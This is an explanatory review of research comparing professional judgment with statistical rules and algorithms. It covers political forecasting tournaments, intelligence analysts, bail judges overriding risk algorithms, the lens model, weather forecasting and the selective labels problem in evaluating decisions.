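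Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds experts had given beforehand to calculate how far an unexpected result should have shifted their beliefs. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If a result should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, the typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and the typical hedgehog to about 74%.

Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so their extreme mistakes tended to cancel out. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of individual foxes, presumably because each fox had already weighed several points of view.

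Openness to many possibilities could also make experts' forecasts worse. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum in Quebec and economic downturns. The probabilities should still have added up to 100%, but they added up to 158% across all the experts and 209% among foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once they had imagined it. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

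### Adjusting scores for experts' defences

Experts often defended forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Tetlock was writing soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when some of its supporters insisted that the missing weapons would still be found, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been "the right mistake". His forecasters gave similar defences, and also argued that their predictions had almost come true. Tetlock tested these defences by adjusting the scores in the hedgehogs' favour, but according to Collins, no adjustment closed the gap with the foxes.

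A scorer can give experts partial credit for near misses. Suppose an expert says there is an 80% chance that a province will vote to secede, and the vote narrowly fails. The usual Brier penalty, which counts only whether the event happened, is 0.8² = 0.64. A lenient scorer could treat the narrow defeat as 0.3 of a secession, which reduces the penalty to (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. The penalty for a rival who said 10% would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, still far below the first expert's. Tetlock's experts often said their own wrong forecasts had nearly come true, but almost never made the same allowance for others.

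Adjusting scores for the "right mistake" defence, that missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm, can change which expert scores better. Suppose ten wars seem possible and one breaks out. An alarmist gave each a 40% chance, and a calmer expert gave each 10%. The calmer expert has the better Brier score, 0.09 against the alarmist's 0.18. But if an error about the war that happened counts four times as much as an error about one that didn't, the alarmist's total penalty is 2.88 and the calmer expert's is 3.33. The alarmist has the lower penalty whenever the first kind of error counts more than three times as much as the second. Hedgehogs could therefore have caught up under this kind of adjustment, so it is more informative that they didn't.

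If experts say that a forecast was wrong only about timing, a scorer can extend the deadline and check again. Some hedgehogs argued that even the study's longer periods were too short to reveal the trends they saw. But they disagreed about what those trends were, so at most a few of them could have been right.

Experts' defences of forecasts that look wrong are sometimes fair in a single case. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by some date. If there is no clash, a forecaster who gave it a substantial chance looks worse than one who nearly ruled it out. But one trigger-happy junior officer might have been enough to start a clash. The first forecaster may therefore have judged the danger correctly, but only a record over many such questions can show whether they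 did.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study measured how experts usually forecast, and the experts had little incentive to do their best. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, began a tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could become. Five research programmes gave probabilities on more than 200 questions that the intelligence community had chosen, on topics from the price of oil to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The programmes competed on their Brier scores, added up over time and across questions.

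The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. It recruited thousands of volunteers, most of whom were not specialists. Its best method of combining their forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other research programmes by 40%.

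Tetlock and colleagues attribute this success to four things:

| Method | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | About 10% of the lead over other programmes' forecasters |
| Training people to avoid common biases | About 10% better than no training |
| Having people work in teams or trade in prediction markets | About 10% better than working alone |
| Combining forecasts with a statistical formula | 35% better than a simple average |

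In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Teams and markets improved forecasts by about the same amount. The project randomly assigned people to training, teams and markets, so these effects probably aren't due to better forecasters choosing better conditions. However, all the figures come from the winning team.

The formula's large effect may seem surprising, since it added no information. It worked by making the average forecast more extreme. Suppose two people start out thinking an event is as likely as not, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, because the odds multiply: 7/3 × 7/3 is about 5.4 to 1. One common formula for stretching a probability *p* is

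$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where *a* is a number above 1 that researchers estimate from past forecasts. With *a* = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. The formula helps only if forecasters know different things. If both people had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would have been right.

Each year the project also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". These forecasters didn't slip back towards the average, as they would have if they had simply been lucky, although some experts the organisers consulted had expected them to. In the second year, the average forecast of five such teams of 12 beat the target IARPA had set for the fourth year. This is good evidence of lasting skill, but it doesn't show how much of their success came from their own ability and how much from the encouragement of being called "super" and working with other strong forecasters.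 Tetlock and colleagues proposed further experiments to separate these effects.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined which volunteers forecast most accurately, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Skill was consistent over the two years. People were more accurate if they had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics, were more open-minded, had received training or worked in teams. The result for open-mindedness fits Tetlock's findings about foxes. The result for political knowledge doesn't contradict his finding about specialists, because volunteers could differ in general knowledge without being experts in anything.

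### Did the volunteers beat intelligence analysts?

The project's best forecasters are often said to have been about 30% more accurate than intelligence officers who could read classified information. Tetlock and Mellers described their own team's success more cautiously, writing that the tournament's best methods had "reportedly" produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence community, and citing a newspaper column.

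A fair test needs the analysts' probabilities for the same questions on the same dates. Analysts usually write in words, so someone has to decide what number a report implies. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner did this with US intelligence reports and compared the results with a prediction market run within the intelligence community. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that study, disputes the conclusion that the market was more accurate. The people who translated the reports into numbers had also made their own forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's before they read the reports and marginally more accurate afterward. The numbers they attributed to the reports were closely related to their personal forecasts, so the study may partly have measured the readers' opinions. The same problem affects any attempt to score written reports against the project's volunteers, who weren't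 part of this comparison.

Mandel and Barnes avoided most of this problem because they found analysts who already used numbers. Between 2005 and 2011, 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put probabilities on forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the unit later checked what had happened. Of the 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the AUC was 0.94. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into

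$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

for uncertainty, discrimination and calibration error. The forecasts therefore explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182/0.240), compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's forecasters.

The analysts were also too cautious. The best simple correction that Mandel and Barnes found using the unit's own scale changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 90% to certainty. The analysts were more underconfident about harder and more important questions, whereas studies usually find that people are most overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful not to overstate their case when a mistake would have serious consequences.

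The forecasts still score well when unclear ones are included, so leaving those out doesn't explain these results. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" instead of a number, and about 20% of those with numbers had no clear outcome. Treating every vague forecast as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090.

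Easy questions may explain more of the analysts' accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers point out that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means that the analysts were right and at least 90% sure. One such forecast said that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. A rule that always predicted no dramatic change might also have got many of these questions right, but Mandel and Barnes didn't compare the analysts with such a rule. The base rate, the share of forecast events that occurred, is a poor substitute because it depends partly on whether forecasts were worded to say that something would happen or that it wouldn't.

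A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 that used phrases such as "likely". It again found very good calibration and discrimination, but also underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the forecasts did well mainly because their topics were easy, partly because the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. But key judgments are the ones that matter to the reader, and they can still be about easy questions.

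Tetlock and Mellers report that their best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. The similar scores weaken the assumption that talented amateurs would easily beat every group of professional analysts, but they don't show that the two groups were equally skilled, because the questions were different.

### Legal experts and the Supreme Court

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, Martin and colleagues (2004) tried to predict every US Supreme Court case in the term that began in October 2002, using the same questions for legal experts and a statistical model. According to the project's website at Washington University in St. Louis, three experts predicted each case, while one model, based on the Court's past decisions, predicted them all. The experts and the model made their predictions before oral argument. The model used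 general characteristics of each case and ignored its specific facts and law.

The model correctly predicted whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's ruling in 75% of cases, and the experts did so in 59.1%. The experts were slightly better than the model at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9% correct. They could be better on votes but worse on outcomes because someone who predicts eight of the nine votes correctly can still get the outcome wrong if the Court splits five to four. The Court overturns most of the rulings it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would probably have beaten the experts as well.

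After the model's victory, crowds of human forecasters consistently beat algorithms at predicting case outcomes, according to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026). But in a test on a single term, which began in October 2024, Stiglitz's own AI model got 82% of cases right and did better than humans.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The three main studies of political forecasting differ in several ways at once:

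| | Tetlock's experts | IARPA tournament | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Often five years or more | Similar to the Canadian study | 96% under a year |
| Who chose the questions | The researchers | The intelligence community | The analysts, in the course of their work |
| Accountability | Anonymous | Open competition | Answerable to managers and officials |
| Who produced the forecast | Individuals | Individuals, teams and formulas | An analyst, with managers and often colleagues |
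| Confidence | Too high | About right | Too low |

Accuracy probably depends a great deal on the time horizon. Tetlock and Mellers say that the experts in the 2005 book did worst on long-range questions. Weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals, also lose most of their accuracy beyond about a week. The Canadian forecasts that looked more than six months ahead were no less accurate than the shorter ones. But almost all of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, so they provide little evidence about five-year forecasts.

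Accountability is another plausible explanation. The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity to persuade them to take part. In earlier experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments were less overconfident. But managers and colleagues also helped shape the Canadian forecasts, so the benefit could have come from teamwork, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

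Feedback seems less essential for telling likely events from unlikely ones, because the Canadian analysts did this very well without regular scores, though scores might have helped them become more confident. Experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts, but senior Canadian analysts did better than junior ones, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.91. Since only 15 analysts produced all the forecasts, a few talented people could account for that gap.

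Political experts also err in different directions. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys experts about American democracy, has asked them to predict events such as deadly violence over election results. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 harmful events with clear outcomes. The wider sample had an average of 254 expert forecasts per event. The experts were far too pessimistic. Making their forecasts more extreme, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadians' forecasts, would have increased the error for any harmful event they wrongly thought more likely than not.

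Differences in question difficulty are the hardest to correct for. It is easier to get a good score forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it varies little, than in St. Louis. Mandel and Barnes asked experts to rate each question's difficulty, but only after the events, so hindsight bias could have affected the ratings. Tetlock and Mellers would prefer ratings made in advance, but they admit that this is also hard, because raters would have to predict how unpredictable the world will be.

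## When does professional judgment beat a simple rule?

Professionals did worse than simple rules or only matched them in most of the older studies, while doctors did about as well as statistical models in the newer medical studies. Some professionals may do better than others because they know relevant facts that the rule leaves out, recognise rare cases to which the rule doesn't apply, or have learned their skill in a stable environment with fast and clear feedback.

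### How much does extra knowledge have to be worth?

Psychologists answer this with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades from a file of recorded facts, such as test scores and school marks. Researchers fit one weighted sum of those facts to the grades that the students actually get, and another to the officer's own predictions. Psychologists call a formula fitted to someone's own past calls a model of the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two formulas:

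$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every term is a correlation:

| Term | Correlation between | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | the judgments and the outcomes | the judge's accuracy |
| *R*<sub>e</sub> | the best weighted sum and the outcomes | how far the recorded facts predict the outcome |
| *R*<sub>s</sub> | the model of the judge and the judgments | how consistently the judge applies one set of weights |
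| *G* | the predictions of the two formulas | how well the judge's weights match the best ones |
| *C* | what each formula leaves unexplained | knowledge that neither formula contains |

*C* is positive when the judge's departures from their own formula tend to go in the right direction. This can happen because the judge knows something nobody recorded, or because the judge uses recorded facts in a way that a weighted sum can't, such as treating two symptoms as serious only when they occur together.

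The equation follows from splitting both the judgments and the outcomes into a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts explains and a leftover part. The usual way of fitting the weighted sums guarantees that the leftovers are uncorrelated with the recorded facts. Any correlation between judgments and outcomes must therefore come from the two explained parts, which gives the first term, or from the two leftovers, which gives the second.

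Take a judge whose weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9), who is fairly consistent (*R*<sub>s</sub> = 0.8) and who knows a little that the file doesn't contain (*C* = 0.1). The recorded facts predict the outcome fairly well (*R*<sub>e</sub> = 0.7). Then

$$r = 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.714 \times 0.6 = 0.504 + 0.043 \approx 0.55$$

The model of this judge uses the same weights every time, so its correlation with the outcomes is *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub> = 0.63. The model lacks the judge's extra knowledge, but that knowledge raised the judge's correlation by only 0.04, while inconsistency lowered it by 0.13. The judge would need a *C* above about 0.29 to beat the model, and above about 0.46 to beat the best weighted sum, which correlates 0.70 with the outcomes.

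*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, a task Dawes later reused. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, then compared the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The only plausible explanation, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that people judge the same information differently on different occasions.

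The gain was small, though. In Dawes's figures, the average model's correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the average clinician. Dawes also tried random weights, keeping only the right direction for each score, and they reached 0.30. So the clinicians' particular weights added very little, and most of the improvement came from applying reasonable weights consistently.

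Karelaia and Hogarth gathered almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks in 78 papers. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and the predictions of models of the judges had a correlation of 0.64. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises in which people learned to predict a number from two or three other numbers.

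The advantage of a model of the judge over the judge looks smaller in realistic work. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions and in which judges received no feedback. Of the 39 results they list from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model did better in 28, the judge did better in 10, and one was a tie. The median gain from using the model was only 0.04. Managers who predicted which insurance salesmen would succeed were among the judges who did better, beating the models of themselves by 0.08.

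### Facts the rule lacks

If professionals beat a simple rule because of a high *C*, then *C* should be higher when they can look for information themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures support this. *C* averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the facts, compared with 0.03 where researchers gave them the numbers. The model's advantage over the judge was 0.05 in the first kind of task and 0.10 in the second.

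Experts likewise used more knowledge that the formulas missed:

| Average | Novices, 200 tasks | Experts, 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with outcomes | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Model of the judge | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Best weighted sum (*R*<sub>e</sub>) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Extra knowledge (*C*) | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The experts had harder tasks, so the top row doesn't show that they were worse than novices. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences between tasks, they found no clear effect of expertise on accuracy. But the experts were almost as accurate as the models of their own judgments, while the novices were much less accurate than theirs.

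Matching the best weighted sum is much harder. With the experts' average figures, the lens equation implies that a typical expert would need a *C* of about 0.23 to match the model of themselves, which isn't far above the actual 0.17, but about 0.86 to match the best weighted sum. The 0.86 is somewhat too high because researchers fitted the best weighted sum to the same cases they scored it on. Even so, a modest amount of extra knowledge is unlikely to make up for both poor weights and inconsistency.

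The most informative test of extra knowledge comes from a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm when deciding which defendants to release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which the researchers define as missing a court date or being arrested again.

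The algorithm gave defendants points for facts such as their age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw its scores and recommendation in a short report, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any concerns a court officer had noted. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

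A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the researchers could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

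An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Overall, the judges chose so poorly that 15.9% of the defendants they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

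The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share of better judges could be close to zero or above 20%. But luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. About 95% of the judges did worse than a machine-learning algorithm that was slightly more accurate than the city's point system.

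The researchers sorted the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. Few judges had enough cases for a confident estimate of their skill, so the "high-skill" group included everyone with more than about a 10% chance of being at least as good as the algorithm. Some of its members may have been worse than the algorithm. As a group, they lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

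The two groups used the algorithm's facts in almost the same way. They overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues then modeled the judges, as Goldberg had done, by predicting each group's releases from the facts the algorithm used. The two models would have produced nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In lens model terms, *C* was positive for the high-skill group and negative for the low-skill group.

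Both groups of judges had extra facts, but only the high-skill judges used them well. The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whom court officers had flagged as a threat or who faced charges of violence against an adult, although those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race, while the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

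Events unrelated to the defendant also affected the low-skill judges' decisions. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

Two findings make it less certain that the better judges succeeded by predicting better. First, adding the extra facts from the court's reports to the models of the judges barely changed the models' results, so most of the better judges' advantage came from something the researchers hadn't captured. Second, the better judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to make drug or alcohol conditions part of a defendant's release and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevented some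 misconduct, part of these judges' success came from changing what defendants did, which a ranking of defendants by risk can't do.

Neither experience nor political affiliation distinguished the high-skill judges from the rest. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but with 62 judges and many characteristics to test, that could be due to chance. A court therefore couldn't easily tell in advance which judges to let override the algorithm, and would have to score their past overrides.

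### Rare cases that break the rule

The standard argument for letting professionals overrule a formula is Meehl's example of a regular filmgoer who has just broken his leg. The argument is sound in his case because the broken leg is beyond dispute, too rare in past cases for the formula to account for, and nearly certain to keep him from going to the cinema.

Professionals make mistakes when they treat much weaker signs as if they were as decisive as a broken leg. A defendant's out-of-state address, for example, is only one more weak clue, though a judge may see it as a decisive exception. Meehl thought clinicians should very rarely overrule a formula.

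If all mistakes matter equally, overriding a rule's yes-or-no predictions helps only when the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the professional picks. Suppose a rule is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a professional reverses 20 of its predictions, including five of the ten that were wrong. The professional has real insight, since a quarter of the reversed predictions were wrong, compared with a tenth of all the rule's predictions. But the reversals correct five mistakes and create 15 new ones, so accuracy drops from 90% to 80%.

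That standard is much easier to meet when the rule is poor. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the professional has to pick cases that are more than five times as likely as average to be mistakes. If it is right 60% of the time, they only have to be more than 1.25 times as likely. A hospital or court therefore has more reason to allow overrides when its rule is poor.

The evidence suggests that professionals override simple rules too often. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online summary of the research, notes that statistical formulas outperform even experts who have seen the formula's answer, apparently because they give their own opinions too much weight. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who more often overruled a test's recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which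 most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which cases are real exceptions to a rule. Mata (2026), in *Evidence-based decision making*, cites a 2015 review that found a correlation of only about 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when information fits into a coherent story, even if the information is flimsy. They think experts can be good at noticing that a case is unusual. But noticing that a patient fits no familiar pattern gives a doctor reason to order more tests, not a diagnosis.

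Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and managers then adjust the forecasts when they have information the software lacks, such as a coming promotion. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the actual outcomes. In three of the companies, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average.

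Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. This would make sense if managers make large changes when they have important information missing from the forecast and small ones when they only have a feeling. Managers were also much less likely to improve a forecast when they raised it than when they lowered it, and their increases were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. A company could use such results to set a policy, such as rejecting small changes and asking for a written reason for any increase.

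The sales managers did better than the bail judges, perhaps because of the kind of information they had. A promotion has a known date and a predictable effect on whether sales rise or fall, and the company learns within weeks how much it sold. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

### Stable environments and clear feedback

Kahneman became known for documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions seemed remarkably good. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

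Nurses in intensive care units for newborns appear to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified several signs that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

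Feedback can also be fast but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on the ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he infected the patients by not washing his hands in between.

James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in 1992 by sorting occupations according to how well their experienced members performed:

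| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

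The occupations where experts did well had more predictable outcomes and better feedback. Shanteau also noticed that these experts more often judged things that stay the same, such as soil, than things that change, such as people.

However, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular kind of judgment meets the two conditions than whether a whole profession does. The Canadian intelligence analysts did very well on short-range questions, although their profession is on the list of poor performers. Kahneman and Klein explain such cases by saying that expertise is usually patchy. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst who can predict a company's profits may be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

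Much of the evidence for skilled intuition also comes from a weaker test than the one used in studies of rules. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare them with less experienced people. Choosing experts this way relies on agreement between professionals, so even a true expert by this standard could predict less accurately than a formula. Kahneman and Klein accept that experienced clinicians may well predict better than beginners but worse than a weighted sum.

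A regular environment helps a simple rule as well as a professional. If reliable clues exist and people record them, a formula can be fitted to past cases, often fewer than a person would need to learn from. Kahneman and Klein think that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. When the clues are weak, algorithms detect them better and use them consistently. When the clues are almost perfect, as for an automatic train at an airport, people do worse because their attention sometimes lapses. Professionals therefore have their best chance between these extremes, especially when nobody has written the clues down, as with the nurses.

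To build a good rule, someone needs to know which facts to include, have a reliable measure of the outcome and enough similar past cases, and expect that conditions won't soon change. These requirements often go unmet. A fire chief entering a burning building, for example, has no table of past fires to consult. In such situations professional judgment is the better choice because no good rule is available, which doesn't show how accurate the judgment is.

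Weather forecasters have good clues, and they get quick feedback because they learn the next day whether it rained. The computer models they are compared with are also strong. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that, according to US National Weather Service figures, human forecasters improved on the computer's rain forecasts by about 25% and on its temperature forecasts by about 10%. The forecasters saw the computer's output before making their own predictions, so they succeeded by overriding a model, not by working without one.

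Kahneman and Klein cite a study that found weather forecasters less successful at forecasting hail, a rare event, than at routine forecasts of temperature and rain. Simple rules may be most likely to fail on rare events, but professionals also have the fewest chances to learn from them.

The computer models have improved a great deal since Silver's figures. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024) tested GenCast, a Google DeepMind AI model that learned from decades of past weather. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The study compared two computer systems, so it doesn't show whether human forecasters still add anything. Testing that would require recording the AI's forecast, letting forecasters change it, and scoring both versions.

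Feedback about outcomes may not be what produces skill. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, people improved with practice, and the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes rose by 0.18 over an average of about 100 trials. But after the researchers allowed for other differences between the tasks, telling people the right answer after each trial made no detectable difference. Telling them how the facts were related to the outcome did help them choose better weights and apply them more consistently.

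These were mostly short laboratory tasks, and a forecaster who learns the outcome every day for ten years might gain much more. Still, single outcomes are hard to learn from when the clues are only loosely related to them, because good judgments often turn out wrong and bad ones right. This may be why experience improves clinicians' accuracy so little, though they also often don't learn what happened to their patients. Mata cites a review that put the benefit of experience at about 0.15 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one only about 54% of the time.

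### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

The conditions also depend on one another. Extra facts help only a professional who has learned which ones matter, and exceptional cases give judgment an advantage only if the professional can tell them from ordinary ones.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professional knows relevant facts that the rule lacks | About 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm; experts nearly match the models of themselves | About 90% of the judges did worse, although they had the same extra facts | Good that such facts can help; weak that they usually do |
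| The case is a rare and obvious exception | Large changes to sales forecasts tended to improve them | Small changes often did harm; most judges' overrides were no better than chance | Moderate for large, specific exceptions; poor for hunches |
| The environment is stable and feedback is fast and clear | Weather forecasters improved on computer forecasts; Shanteau's list of occupations | Stability helps rules too; feedback on outcomes alone did little in short experiments | Moderate for learning a skill; weak for beating a rule |
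| No adequate rule exists | Kahneman and Klein's list of what a rule requires | Without a rival, nobody can measure the professional's advantage | Mostly argument |

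## When is the later outcome a misleading yardstick?

An outcome can be a misleading measure of a judgment even when everyone records it honestly. The decision may prevent anyone from observing the outcome, or the prediction may change it. The outcome may also depend partly on luck, reflect only some of what the professional was trying to achieve, or influence the people who grade the judgment. Several of these problems favor either the professional or the rule, so they can determine which one appears to perform better.

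### Decisions that hide the outcome

If a judge jails a defendant who would have come to every hearing, no record will ever show the mistake, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and here the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be seen. The problem resembles verification bias in diagnosis but is harder to fix, because no extra test can show what a jailed defendant would have done.

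In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether the loan officer or the software was right about loans that the officer had approved and the software would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved. Researchers can therefore test a rule where it is stricter than the professional, but not where it is more lenient.

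A researcher can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. This assumption is unfair to a judge who notices something the records leave out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and the judge jails the 40 who have such a tattoo and releases the other 60, of whom six miss court. A researcher who has only the records would expect ten missed court dates if the judge had released all 100. But if 30 of the tattooed defendants would have missed court, the true number is 36.

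Kleinberg and colleagues found a comparison that avoids most of this guesswork. They used records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. As in Angelova and colleagues' bail study, cases went to judges almost at random, at least within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

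The most lenient fifth of the judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched that of the stricter group. They didn't have to guess any outcomes, because they had records of how all of these people had behaved after release.

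The stricter judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1% with the same number of extra detentions, or matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. All of its extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with a third of the judges'.

This comparison would be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers not shown in the records, because the algorithm would then get credit for their skill. In that case, we would expect the people they released to have behaved better than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign of this.

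They also estimated what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, which does require guesses about jailed defendants. Using similar released defendants as a guide, they estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% at the judges' own release rate, or jail 42.0% fewer people with no change in missed court dates. When they assumed the worst case for the algorithm, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court, these reductions shrank to about 14% and 19%.

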